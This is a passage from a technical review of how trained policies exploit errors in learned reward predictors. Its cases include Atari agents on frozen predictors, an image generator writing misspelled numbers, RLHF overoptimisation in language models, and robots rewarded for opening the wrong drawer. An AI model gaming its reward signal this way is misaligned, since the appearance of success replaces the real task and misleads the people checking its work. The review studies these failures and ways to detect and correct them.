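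where p(τ) is the likelihood of the sequence according to the model and λ controls how realistic it has to be. A judge labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the researchers refit the predictor and search again. If the judge labels a highly scored state as unsafe or neutral, the search has found a false positive. The method also searches for sequences with low predicted reward, sequences on which several networks disagree, and sequences unlike those already labelled.

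One experiment used a square map with a goal region near the lower left corner and a trap near the upper right. The initial labels covered neutral positions near the start and good ones farther up and to the right, inside the goal region. The predictor extrapolated from these labels and gave even higher scores to positions farther in that direction, so the first high-scoring positions that the search found were in the upper right corner. After the judge labelled them neutral, later searches found positions inside the goal region.

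When Reddy and colleagues started their agent in the upper right corner, it avoided the trap and reached the goal. Agents whose predictors had learned only from behaviour in the training environment never succeeded. The researchers had designed the comparison so that those predictors would rarely receive a label near the trap. When the agent started in its usual place, their method did no better than the alternatives. Removing only the search for high predicted reward did not hurt performance on this map either, so the experiment mainly supports the combination of searches.

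In a car racing game with image observations, loosely constrained searches produced incomprehensible sequences. Leike and colleagues had warned that a model might generate hypothetical videos that people can't interpret. The searches worked best when they started from a real game state and allowed only next states that the model predicted. In all these experiments, a program that knew the true reward supplied the labels, so the results don't show how well people would judge the sequences.

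*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) tested the approach with people in a three-dimensional environment and concluded that it was feasible there. People spent 160 person-hours exploring safely to train the model of the environment and 10 person-hours drawing reward curves to train the predictor.

Leike and colleagues propose training agents to find weaknesses in a predictor, then having people review the failures and add them to the labelled set. They caution that this could require too many labels to be practical. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models, using reinforcement learning to find responses that one predictor scores highly but on which other predictors disagree.

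### Written numbers in generated images

Black and colleagues also found a clear case of exploitation by a policy that controlled the whole input. They trained an image generator to produce pictures that matched a prompt. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, described each picture, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt in meaning. When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write something resembling the number instead of drawing that many. One picture shows eight turtles below the words "sixx ttutttas".

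This scorer had not been trained on judgements of the generator's pictures, so it wasn't a reward predictor in the usual sense. But text in a picture often matches what the picture shows, so the error resembles reliance on a correlated feature. The paper gives examples of the behaviour but does not report how often it occurred.

The generator eventually produced pure noise when it was trained to make images that compress poorly. The reward was the size of the compressed file, so there was no network to fool, even though the noise resembles an adversarial pattern. To deal with such failures, Black and colleagues inspected the images and chose the last version of each generator before it deteriorated. Inspection would not work for an exploit that people can't see.

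### Scores that change with the wording

Some robot reward predictors receive a written instruction as well as images of the robot. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such predictors give the same behaviour the same score when only the wording changes. Its benchmark, RoboRMBench, contains 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 paraphrased instructions. The paraphrases use synonyms, restructure the sentence, or switch between describing the action and describing the desired result. Three language models filtered out paraphrases that changed the meaning. Human annotators objected to only one of a sample of 169 that passed the filter.

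The predictors rated progress from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted 1 or 2 as failure and 4 or 5 as success. They measured how often a recording counted as both a failure and a success under different paraphrases. When the paraphrases switched between action and result, this happened for 60.7% of recordings with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 30.0% with GPT-5.1. The rate was 8.6% with RoboReward-4B, a smaller model trained specifically on robot rewards. The benchmark's recordings come from the same project as that model, which may have given it an advantage.

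These percentages count a recording if there is any contradiction among its paraphrases, so they are much higher than the chance that a single paraphrase changes the verdict. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 26.4% of paraphrases reversed the verdict under the original instruction.

A paraphrase of the instruction meets the broad definition of an adversarial input, since it leaves the task unchanged but can greatly change the predicted reward. The policy can't reword the instruction, however, because the engineer chooses the wording. As with other errors, a wording does harm only if it makes some bad behaviour score higher than good behaviour.

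Jeung and colleagues also had each predictor choose the best of 20 recordings for a task. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same average scoring error, but Gemini was much more sensitive to wording. The recordings it chose had an average true progress score of 3.22, compared with 3.98 for Claude and 3.16 for random choice. Across 11 predictors, sensitivity to wording correlated at 0.88 with the loss from choosing a worse recording. Wording may not have caused all of this loss, because sensitive predictors may also have other faults. The benchmark shows that predictors are fragile, but it does not show that policies exploit this, because the researchers did not train a policy on any of the scores.

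Averaging scores over several paraphrases reduced both contradictions and scoring errors but required more calls to the predictor. The researchers therefore trained a four-billion-parameter model on correct progress scores, adding a penalty when scores varied between paraphrases. Contradictions fell from 20.0% to 5.7% for the action-and-result paraphrases. Much of this improvement may have come from training on correct scores, since RoboReward-4B reached 8.6% without the penalty.

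### Tests for adversarial inputs

People can often see that a policy has failed at its task. To decide whether it used an adversarial input in the strict sense, they also need to know whether the feature that misled the predictor is visible. Researchers can check this by comparing the exploited episode with a similar failure that the predictor scores correctly. For example, they can compare the folded Reacher arm with and without spinning, and anyone can see the spinning. The writing above the turtles and the overrated corner of the square map are just as visible. The Atari agents that moved in loops, described earlier, collected rewards from the games themselves, so they did not need to mislead a network.

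Researchers can also test whether an exploit transfers by scoring the same episodes with a separately trained predictor. A low score suggests that the error was specific to the first network. The overrated cells in the two-room experiment were probably network-specific errors, since averaging five networks made the retrained policies reliable. But those errors came from missing labels, so failure to transfer doesn't prove that an input is adversarial. Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial images could also fool separately trained classifiers, so an exploit that transfers may still be adversarial.

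The transfer test is more useful for checking whether an error comes from something the predictors share, such as their labels. In the square map experiment, the predicted reward was the average of four networks trained on the same labels, so most of them probably overrated the corner. A second predictor trained on the Reacher predictor's labels might also reward spinning. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) argues that disagreement between predictors fails to reveal exploits when their training data have the same biases. An independent set of labels would make the test stronger.

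Black and colleagues came closest to a transfer test on generated images when they trained an image generator on one scorer and evaluated it with another. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the second scorer's ratings began to fall within 25,000 queries to the first. However, the first scorer predicted human preferences for images given a prompt, while the second predicted beauty, so they could disagree about an image without either being wrong.

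Another test is to change the input slightly and see whether the predicted reward stays high. In the earlier image example, shifting the adversarial pattern by one pixel would reduce its effect from 1.23 to about 0.01 if neighbouring weights had unrelated signs. Adding random noise as large as the pattern would barely reduce its effect, so noise alone is a poor test, and moving the camera slightly would be more informative.

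The spinning arm would probably pass this test, since an arm that spins slightly slower should still earn a high predicted reward. The writing in the turtle picture was misspelled, which suggests that its exact form didn't matter either, although Black and colleagues did not test this. In the two-room grid, moving the agent one cell could remove the excess reward, because the network's input represents neighbouring cells as unrelated. That error is fragile even though a person can see exactly where the agent is.

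None of these experiments applied all three tests, and none demonstrated that a policy had exploited an imperceptible pattern. Researchers who look for exploits by watching episodes may miss a cause they can't see. Comparing predicted and true returns could reveal such an exploit. Researchers made this comparison in the Reacher and two-room experiments, but the predictors there received positions or speeds instead of camera images. Better evidence would come from training policies on an image-based predictor in a task with a known true reward, then comparing failures that look alike but receive very different scores.

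## What changes when the predictor is frozen, updated or used on recorded data

A policy can exploit an error only if training leads it to behaviour that the predictor overrates and the predictor stays wrong long enough for the policy to adapt. Engineers influence both conditions by how they combine labelling with policy training. If they freeze the predictor, they fit it once and then train the policy on it for as long as they like, so any error the policy finds remains available. If they update the predictor, a judge labels clips of the policy's latest behaviour and the engineers refit the predictor to those labels, so an exploit can lose its reward once the judge has seen it. If they train the policy offline, it learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes without acting. This keeps the policy close to recorded behaviour, but the predictor may overrate some of that behaviour too.

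### Labels from the start of training only

Christiano and colleagues normally collected labels throughout training. In Atari games, they began with 500 comparisons between clips of an untrained policy and added the rest as the policy improved. To test whether the later labels mattered, they also tried collecting all of the about 5,000 labels at the beginning. The resulting agents performed poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and the players repeated the same sequence of shots in extremely long rallies.

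The researchers' explanation is that the policy visits different states as it learns, so a predictor fitted to early behaviour captures only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player misses most balls and rarely scores, so clips of its play contain plenty of evidence that losing a point is bad but little that winning one is good. A predictor can learn from these clips that the policy should avoid losing points, and an endless rally does that.

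This is a milder failure than the spinning arm. An endless rally has a true return of about 0, compared with −21 for losing every point and 21 for winning every point. If the predictor gave no reward for scoring, it would rate a winning player about as highly as an endless rally. The rally would then fail the second condition of the two-part test, because the predictor would not rank the worse policy higher.

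### Frozen predictors in nine Atari games

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested frozen predictors more directly, using nine games: Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert, Seaquest, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In the main method, the agent first imitated recordings of an expert player, then trained on a predictor fitted to comparisons between clips of 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. The full schedule had 6,800 labels, with 500 at the start and 6,300 spread over 50 million steps of play. In most experiments, a program generated the labels from the game score. The labelled clips contained at most 340,000 steps, which is 0.7% of the agent's experience.

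The researchers then took the predictor from the best run in each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than the agents trained with updating, even though the frozen predictor had all its labels from the start. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted return rose sharply during training while the game score collapsed.

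The published curves show only one run per game, but they are strong evidence of exploitation. Late in each run, the policy had a higher predicted return and a lower true return than earlier in the same run, which weak reinforcement learning can't explain. Each predictor came from the most successful run, so the researchers had not picked poor ones.

Ibarz and colleagues link the loopholes to imprecise timing of the predicted reward. Their predictors matched the game score better over 1,000 steps than over 25. Suppose collecting a key earns 1 point, but the predictor spreads the point evenly over the ten steps to the key, 0.1 for each. A clip of the whole approach gets the correct total. But an agent that takes nine steps towards the key, walks back and starts again collects 0.9 each time without touching the key. If the predictor gives 0 for each step back, the agent can do this 55 times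 in 1,000 steps, for a predicted return of about 50 and a true return of 0.

A set of 6,800 labels also contains fewer informative comparisons for Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye than for a game like Enduro, where the agent earns points continuously. Points are rare in the first two games, so in many pairs neither clip includes any points, and the program labels the pair a tie.

### Correcting an exploit during training

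Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when they froze the predictor. When they kept updating it, an exploit appeared in the labelled clips once it made up a significant part of the policy's behaviour. The judge could then prefer other clips, and refitting the predictor to those preferences would lower the exploit's predicted reward.

How quickly this happens depends on the rate of labelling. In the Atari experiments, the predictor stayed fixed for 100,000 steps at a time, and the labelling rate after T steps was roughly proportional to

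5 million / (T + 5 million).

This works out at about 50 new pairs of clips per 100,000 steps at the start of training and about 5 at the end. Because the researchers chose clips at random, an exploit that took up half of the agent's play near the end would appear in about five new clips per 100,000 steps, and the judge would soon see it. An exploit that took up 1% of play would appear in about one clip per million steps. The delay was longer with human judges, who labelled clips in batches about every six hours. The agent played roughly 1.2 million steps between batches.

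The policy can exploit an error until the predictor is corrected. Ibarz and colleagues saw the game score drop temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when labels were noisy. In a simulator, such a drop wastes only computing time, but a physical robot would carry out the bad behaviour.

The agents' training method may have helped them recover. It stored past experience, including the expert's recordings, and recalculated the rewards with the current predictor each time it reused that experience. Once the judge had exposed an exploit, the agents could relearn from old episodes with corrected rewards. They also kept taking at least 1% of their actions at random, which gave them a chance to find better behavior.

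Updating can also remove information from the predictor. Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari predictors on only the latest 3,000 labels so that new labels would carry enough weight. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, the predictor was therefore no longer training on the first 2,500, which included all the comparisons of untrained behaviour. This might not harm a policy that has stopped behaving that way, but a new policy would start with such behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues kept every label and still saw new agents fail in three games.

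### Traps from human attempts to help

The judge also has to give useful answers. When Ibarz and colleagues used human contractors instead of a program to judge pairs, the agents did better only in Beamrider, and did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Random mistakes explain part of the decline. People mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs, and simulated errors at those rates did significant harm in Montezuma's Revenge but made little difference in most games.

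Human annotators also tried to guide the agent towards success by rewarding behaviour that looked promising, a practice called reward shaping. In games that require a lot of exploration, the annotator preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in particular directions. This produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator also penalised deaths, which don't reduce the game score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the annotator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The agent could then sometimes benefit from dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit.

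Potential shaping, described earlier, avoids such traps because the agent loses the bonus for moving towards a place when it moves away again. But if a judge prefers clips of movement towards a door and is indifferent to movement away from it, the predictor learns to give a bonus for approaching the door with no equal penalty for leaving. The agent can then earn the bonus repeatedly by walking back and forth.

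More labels of the same kind might not correct this. A 1.7-second clip can show an agent moving towards the door, but not that it has already done so a hundred times, so the judge could keep approving each approach while disapproving of the behaviour as a whole. Longer clips would show the repetition but take longer to judge. The results with people are also less certain than those with the program, because Ibarz and colleagues had only one run with human labels in each game.

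### Training a new policy on a finished predictor

The retraining test in the two-room experiment measures whether a predictor can train a policy that did not learn alongside it. The original policy trained on a series of predictors, each of which only had to give useful rewards for the policy's behaviour at the time. The new policy starts from random behaviour and has to become competent using only the last predictor.

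McKinney and colleagues argue that if the new policy fails, the method has learned a policy but not a reward function. This may not matter to engineers who need only the original policy, since they can keep it and discard the predictor. But it matters if they later want to train a different network or use a stronger algorithm.

The researchers studied what makes retraining fail in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Every predictor received 2,000 comparisons between 50-step clips, collected in 50 equal batches. They varied how long the policy trained between batches, from about 20,000 steps to about 160,000, for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps. For each total, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five new policies on each resulting predictor.

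More training between batches improved the original policy but made the new ones worse. An engineer who evaluated only the original policy would have chosen the setting that produced the least reusable predictors. The number of comparisons was the same throughout, so a shortage of labels can't explain the difference.

The labelled clips may explain this. In an example with 8 million training steps, most clips had a high true reward because the policy had quickly become good at running. With 1 million steps, the clips covered bad, mediocre and good running more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the predictors with more training between batches fitted the high-reward clips too closely and gave poor guidance to a policy that was still moving at random.

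If that is right, the new policies may not have exploited the predictor. Their predicted returns could have been low as well as their true returns, as with the grid-world agent that never learned to push anything. Unlike in the two-room experiment, the researchers trained the new policies by trial and error and reported their true returns. The result therefore shows that the predictors were poor training signals, but not that the policies found behaviour the predictors overrated.

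The effect may also depend on the task. In a 10-by-10 grid where the agent had to reach one corner, more training between batches did not harm the new policies, although the predictors moved further from the true reward, as measured by EPIC. HalfCheetah's true reward is also very simple, and McKinney and colleagues say it is unclear whether the Atari failures have the same cause.

Ibarz and colleagues concluded that updating the predictor is effective at preventing exploitation in Atari. Their results support this for the policy that trains while a judge keeps labelling its behaviour. They don't show that the finished predictor is accurate, because the same method produced the predictors that new agents exploited in three games. The HalfCheetah experiment shows that a better original policy can come with a less useful predictor. Engineers who stop collecting labels but keep training the policy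 are also using a frozen predictor, and the earlier protection may not last.

### A few large updates for language models

Engineers who train language models on human preferences often update the predictor in a few rounds, which is called iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (iterated RLHF). In each round, they collect preferences between the current model's responses, refit the predictor, freeze it and train the policy on it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi studied four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025).

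Their policy was a language model with 410 million parameters, and most of their predictors had 70 million. A separate reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human judge, so the researchers could calculate the true score of every response. Each round added preferences on 1,000 prompts.

In the first round, the true score fell sharply once the policy had moved a KL distance of about 200 from the original model, and eventually turned negative. After four rounds, the true score stayed positive even at large distances and was closer to the predicted score. But the gains became small after three rounds, and some exploitation remained after the fourth under every design the researchers tried.

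Fitting the predictor to the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest labels or a fixed-size sample from all rounds. By the fourth round, the combined set was four times as large as either alternative, so its advantage may come from the number of labels as well as their variety. At the smaller predictor size, averaging the predictors from different rounds did not work as well as combining the labels, but with predictors of 160 million parameters, averaging their scores or using the lowest score came close.

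The researchers also varied where each round's policy started, and restarting from the original model was the most reliable choice. When they continued from the previous round's policy, it exploited the predictor again in the second round, and its average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the long training, which had made the policy's responses less varied. A corrected predictor can't reward better responses if the policy almost never produces them.

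Starting from a mixture of the old and new policies gave steady improvement but did not fix the runs with the worst exploitation. In the Atari games, however, agents usually recovered during the same run, possibly because their predictors changed every 100,000 steps, so a policy had less time to adapt to any one error. Wolf and colleagues allowed 6,000 training updates on each fixed predictor.

Because every round restarts from the original model, each frozen predictor trains a policy that did not learn alongside it. This also makes the experiment a retraining test, though a mild one, since the policy starts as a competent language model instead of behaving at random. The improvement from round to round therefore suggests that the predictors got better, at least for responses that this policy was likely to produce. The models were small and the simulated judge was always consistent, so larger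 models with human judges could behave differently.

### Training on recorded episodes

Konyushkova et al. and Cabi et al. trained their robot policies offline, using rewards that their predictors had assigned to stored episodes. On the simulated arm, these policies did much better than policies trained to imitate the recordings. Some of the policies on physical robots outperformed the people who had controlled the robots by hand.

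Offline training has its own problem with selection. Many algorithms estimate the value of taking action a in state s as

Q(s,a) = r̂(s,a) + γ max Q(s′,a′),

where r̂ is the predicted reward, s′ is the recorded next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. If the store contains no example of some action in s′, its estimated value is a guess, and the maximum favours guesses that are too high. An agent that acts in the environment can try the action and discover the mistake, but an offline agent can't.

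Designers therefore make offline algorithms pessimistic about anything the recordings don't cover. Some algorithms penalise the policy for departing from recorded behaviour, and others lower the estimated value of rare or missing actions. One method subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the recordings contain an action in a given state. If the penalty is exactly 1/√n, an action recorded once loses 1, while an action recorded 10,000 times loses 0.01.

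This penalty depends on the number of recordings, not the number of labels. Konyushkova and colleagues labelled only a small share of their episodes, so the robot could have done something thousands of times without a judge ever seeing it. If the predictor overrated that behaviour by 0.1 per step, a penalty of 0.01 would remove only a tenth of the error. Pessimism keeps the policy near the recordings, but the predictor may still have to extrapolate from the labelled episodes to much of the recorded data.

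A policy trained on recorded data can also join parts of different episodes instead of repeating whole ones. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) describes an experiment that used recordings of a simulated robot moving between random points in an open maze. After a person compared short segments of these recordings, the robot learned to circle the maze counterclockwise, although no segment contained a complete circle. A policy could assemble an undesired loop in the same way if the predictor overrated certain steps.

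Offline training does not prevent exploitation. In early rounds, Cabi and colleagues' physical robot, mentioned earlier, learned undesired behaviour with a wrongly high predicted reward, even though it did not explore during training.

### Good policies from meaningless rewards

In some offline tasks, however, even a useless predictor does little harm. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the true rewards in recorded datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. In Hopper, a task in which a simulated one-legged robot must move forward quickly without falling, policies trained on these rewards often did much better than the policies that had produced the recordings, and sometimes better than policies trained on the true reward.

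The researchers attribute this to how pessimism interacts with the recordings. The Hopper recordings end when the robot falls, so longer episodes usually have higher scores. A pessimistic algorithm assigns a low value to anything that would happen after a recording ends. It therefore favours behaviour that keeps the robot upright, even if the reward labels contain no information about falling.

In a simplified version of their grid world, an agent can reach a key, which earns a true reward of 1, or touch lava, which earns −1. Either takes ten steps. A recording stops when the agent touches the lava, but an agent that reaches the key stays there until step 100. Suppose the algorithm assigns −1 to each remaining step after a recording stops. If every reward label is zero, the estimated return is 0 for the key and −90 for the lava. If the labels are the negatives of the true rewards, the estimated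 return is −1 for the key and 1 − 90 = −89 for the lava. The agent goes to the key in both cases.

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximising return under whatever reward labels it receives while keeping the policy within the recorded states and actions over the long term. Errors in the reward predictor therefore do little harm if every policy that satisfies this constraint performs well on the true task, but they can lead to a bad policy if some perform badly.

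Christiano and colleagues had removed this source of information from their own tasks. An agent can learn something about the goal from an episode that stops when a robot falls, even if it never sees a reward, so they replaced such endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about from the labels.

Shin and colleagues had found a related effect when they looked for datasets on which to test reward predictors. They set every reward to zero, or to the average reward in the dataset, and compared the resulting policies with policies trained on the true reward. The scores below are averages over three runs:

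| Recorded dataset | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero reward everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium quality | 1152.1 | 1192.8 | 963.6 |
| HalfCheetah, medium quality | 4096.0 | 3984.4 | 3898.3 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 467.8 | 511.1 | 493.1 |
| Small maze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 |
| Medium maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 |

They attribute the good results on expert recordings to imitation. Their algorithm gives more weight to recorded actions that led to better results than expected. With zero reward everywhere, all actions do equally well and get the same weight, so the policy copies the recordings. Copying an expert works well, but copying a robot that moves between random points in a maze doesn't teach the policy to reach a particular goal. But imitation can't explain the best Hopper policies found by Li and colleagues, because those did better than policies trained to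 imitate the same recordings.

A learned predictor can therefore seem accurate when it has contributed nothing. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100, policies trained with Shin and colleagues' learned predictors scored between 89 and 94 on the medium-quality Hopper data. A policy trained on a constant reward, equal to the average, scored 104. In the small maze, their best predictor also led to a score of 94, but the constant reward led to only 13, so the maze result is much better evidence that the predictor had learned the task.

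### When pessimism does not protect the policy

The HalfCheetah recordings all last 1,000 steps, with no early endings to help the policy, so pessimism gives it no reason to prefer good running to bad. With the wrong rewards, Li and colleagues' policies in most cases did no better than imitation. On one dataset, which mixed expert episodes with much worse ones, the policies performed worse the more the reward labels differed from the true reward.

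Varied recordings also weaken the protection, because they give the policy more ways to stay within the data. On datasets produced by many different policies for Hopper and for Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot, wrong rewards generally led to worse policies than the true reward did. Engineers may want varied recordings because they allow a policy to learn new tasks. Cabi and colleagues trained policies for new tasks from a store of recordings collected for many different purposes. A policy trained on such a store depends much more on the predictor being right.

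A predictor that seems adequate with one offline algorithm may fail with another, even on the same recordings. Two algorithms proven to be pessimistic generally produced good policies from wrong rewards when longer recordings had higher scores. Conservative Q-learning, a popular algorithm that lowers the estimated values of unrecorded actions, almost completely failed with wrong rewards on every Walker2d dataset.

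Li and colleagues propose measuring how much a dataset helps by training policies on the zero, random and negated rewards. If J\* is the estimated best true return and J is the lowest true return among these three policies, their measure is

J\* / (J\* − J),

or infinity if J is at least as high as J\*. If the best return is 100 and the worst of the three policies reaches 80, the measure is 5. If that policy reaches only 20, the measure is 1.25. Engineers can use the same three policies as a control for a learned predictor, which should lead to a clearly better policy than any of them.

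Passing this control would not show that the predictor is safe for a policy that learns by trial and error. In offline training, the predictor only has to rank behaviour that the policy can assemble from the recordings. If engineers later let a robot explore while training on the same predictor, it can reach states that pessimism had discouraged during offline training, where the predictor's errors had gone unnoticed.

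Pessimism can also stop a robot from doing what its user wants. Li and colleagues warn that if the recordings favour behaviour the user doesn't want, even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour. Suppose a robot should hand tools to people, but in every recording an operator stopped it as soon as it came near someone. A pessimistic algorithm would assign a low value to approaching people, because the recordings never show what happens next. The robot would learn to stay away from people even if the predictor gave a high reward for handing over a tool.

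## Robots trained on learned visual rewards

In a simulator, a program can look up whether a book is on its shelf or which drawer is open. A physical robot's software can't, so engineers who want the robot to learn by trial and error often compute its reward from camera images. Policies have exploited both the separate success classifiers that earlier systems used for each task and the large models that newer systems use to score videos of many tasks.

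### Asking about the highest-scoring states

In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a robot arm to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book into an empty slot on a shelf. For each task, a user supplied 80 images of success. The reward for a state was log p, where p is the probability a classifier assigned to the camera image showing success.

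Policies trained on a frozen classifier failed in every test trial on all three tasks. Singh and colleagues explain that a policy can reach states unlike the classifier's training examples, and the classifier mistakes some of them for successes. To prevent this in advance, the user would have to supply examples of failure from the whole range of states the robot could reach.

Instead, a person answered questions during training. At regular intervals, the program looked at the states the robot had visited since the last question and picked the one that the classifier rated most likely to be a success. The person said whether it was a success, and the classifier trained on the answer. A run took 25 questions for the mug task, 50 for the cloth task and 75 for the book task, so the person labeled less than half a percent of the states the robot visited.

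A more common rule is to request labels for the states where the classifier is least certain, with p close to 0.5. Singh and colleagues found that this worked less well, although they give no figures for the comparison. Suppose the classifier gives p = 0.99 to a mug standing beside the coaster and p = 0.5 to a mug on the coaster's edge. Under this rule, the robot would request a label for the second state. But the reward is −0.01 for the first state and −0.69 for the second, so training moves the policy towards the first, where the classifier's error would remain. Labelling the first state a failure would also correct the classifier more strongly, because it adds 4.6 to the cross-entropy loss, while either label for the second state adds 0.69.

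Successes are rare early in training, so most uncertain states are probably failures, and the classifier can get plenty of failures without requesting labels. A state with a very high score is either one of the rare successes or a false positive, and a label is useful in either case. However, requesting labels only for high-scoring states misses successes that the classifier scores low.

With the questions alone, the success rate reached 60% for the mug and 100% for the cloth but stayed at 0% for the book. Singh and colleagues also combined the questions with VICE, an existing method that keeps retraining the classifier to treat the states the policy visits as failures. This lowers the reward for overrated states without anyone labelling them, but it can also lower the reward for real successes. The combination reached 100% on all three tasks, while VICE alone reached 0% for the mug, 100%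 for the cloth and 60% for the book.

In the combined method, only positive answers added data, because the classifier already treated the queried states as failures. Its result therefore shows the value of finding more real successes. The version without VICE is better evidence that the questions reduce exploitation, though each success rate comes from only ten trials.

For HIL-SERL, a 2024 system for training physical robots with human help, researchers also collected extra false positives for the success classifiers.

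### Reward models for many tasks

A success classifier works for one task, so each new task requires new examples. Several reward models published in 2026 take a video and a written instruction, and can score tasks they were not trained on. They are vision-language models, first trained on large collections of images and text and then adapted to robot videos.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained two visual reward models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to rate the end of an episode from 1 (no progress) to 5 (task completed). Large robot datasets contain mostly successes, so the researchers created failures by keeping a video and changing its instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. They also cut videos off before the robot had finished. Adding these artificial failures to the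 training data reduced the smaller model's mean absolute error on the test episodes from 1.45 points to 0.85.

The larger model had an error of 0.67 points, the lowest of the 22 models that Lee and colleagues tested. When they used it to train policies on a physical arm, success rose from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey onto a towel and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. Success on the two tasks reached 75% and 90% when a person gave the rewards, and 10% and 45% when the rewards came from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model whose test error was 0.91 points. Each rate comes from 20 trials.

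In simulated tasks, the accuracy of a reward model had a correlation of 0.83 with the performance of the policies trained on it. Lee and colleagues conclude that accuracy on recorded episodes helps predict how well training will go. But the average error doesn't distinguish scores that are too high from those that are too low. Suppose one model scores nine episodes in ten correctly but gives the tenth, a failure, a 5 instead of a 1. A second model scores four episodes in ten one point too low and the rest correctly. Both have a mean absolute error of 0.4, but only the first gives full reward for a failure.

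Lee and colleagues illustrate such errors with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. It gave a 5 to an episode in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut. When they asked it to describe the video, it described a grasp and a pull that had not happened. It also gave a 5 when the robot was still holding the monkey above the towel, and a 2 when the robot had opened the drawer. They report that their own 8-billion-parameter model also makes errors of this kind, which help explain why policies trained on its rewards did worse than those trained on human rewards. The model's average error ranged from 0.10 to 1.39 points across the test datasets.

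### Rewards for picking up the wrong object

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) found that the smaller RoboReward model often gave its highest score when a robot picked up the wrong object. The reward model also determined when the episode ended, so a false positive rewarded the mistake and left the robot no chance to put the object down and try again. Training still raised the success rate from 20% to 55%. In a two-stage task, where the model also determined when the second stage began, the success rate stayed at 20%.

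With Robometer, a reward model that Liang and colleagues trained, the rates rose to 85% and 70%. Robometer has 4 billion parameters and learned from about a million recordings. It estimates progress at each frame, and it was also trained to choose which of two videos better follows an instruction. These comparisons let it learn from failed attempts whose progress nobody had measured, since a successful attempt follows the instruction better than a failed one.

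One test measured how well the reward model's final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful episodes from scenes outside the training data. The measure was Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. A version trained only to estimate progress reached 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. The smaller RoboReward model reached 0.50.

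Liang and colleagues also trained Robometer on pairs of videos with different instructions. For each pair, they gave the model one of the two instructions and set the target progress to zero for the video that didn't match it. This should discourage the model from rewarding the wrong object. But the pairs came from the whole collection, so the two videos probably often differed in scene and action too. When they do, a model can pick the right video from the scene or action, without checking which object the instruction names.

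### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues tested whether policies would exploit this weakness in Robometer. In their main task, a simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer started partly open. They counted an episode as a wrong-object failure if the robot failed the task and the upper drawer ended up more than 20 millimetres further out than it started. The researchers read the drawers' positions from the simulator, while Robometer received only eight camera frames and the instruction.

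The robot used a diffusion policy, which generates movements by removing noise in steps, like the image generator described earlier. The policy had first learned from demonstrations, without a learned reward. Luo and colleagues then trained it by trial and error for 5,040 episodes, using a frozen copy of Robometer to compute the reward. The reward, given at the end of each episode, was Robometer's estimate of the probability that the task had succeeded. Control runs instead rewarded true task completion, measured by how far the middle drawer had opened.

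They also ran policies from both groups on a physical Franka arm without further training. The table gives the percentage of episodes with each outcome:

| Policy | Success, simulation | Wrong object, simulation | Success, robot | Wrong object, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

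In simulation, training on Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points but also raised the rate of wrong-object failures by 10.9 points. An engineer who watched only the success rate would have thought that training was working. These figures are averages over five training runs per reward. Wrong-object failures increased in all five Robometer runs, and the average increase was 9.2 points larger than in the control runs (95% interval 5.4 to 13.0).

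On the physical arm, the gap between the two rewards was 14.2 points, with a wider interval of about 4 to 25. Each reward had three training runs, with 40 trials per run. In these trials, the behaviour carried over from simulation to a real robot, but the trials did not test policies trained on real camera images.

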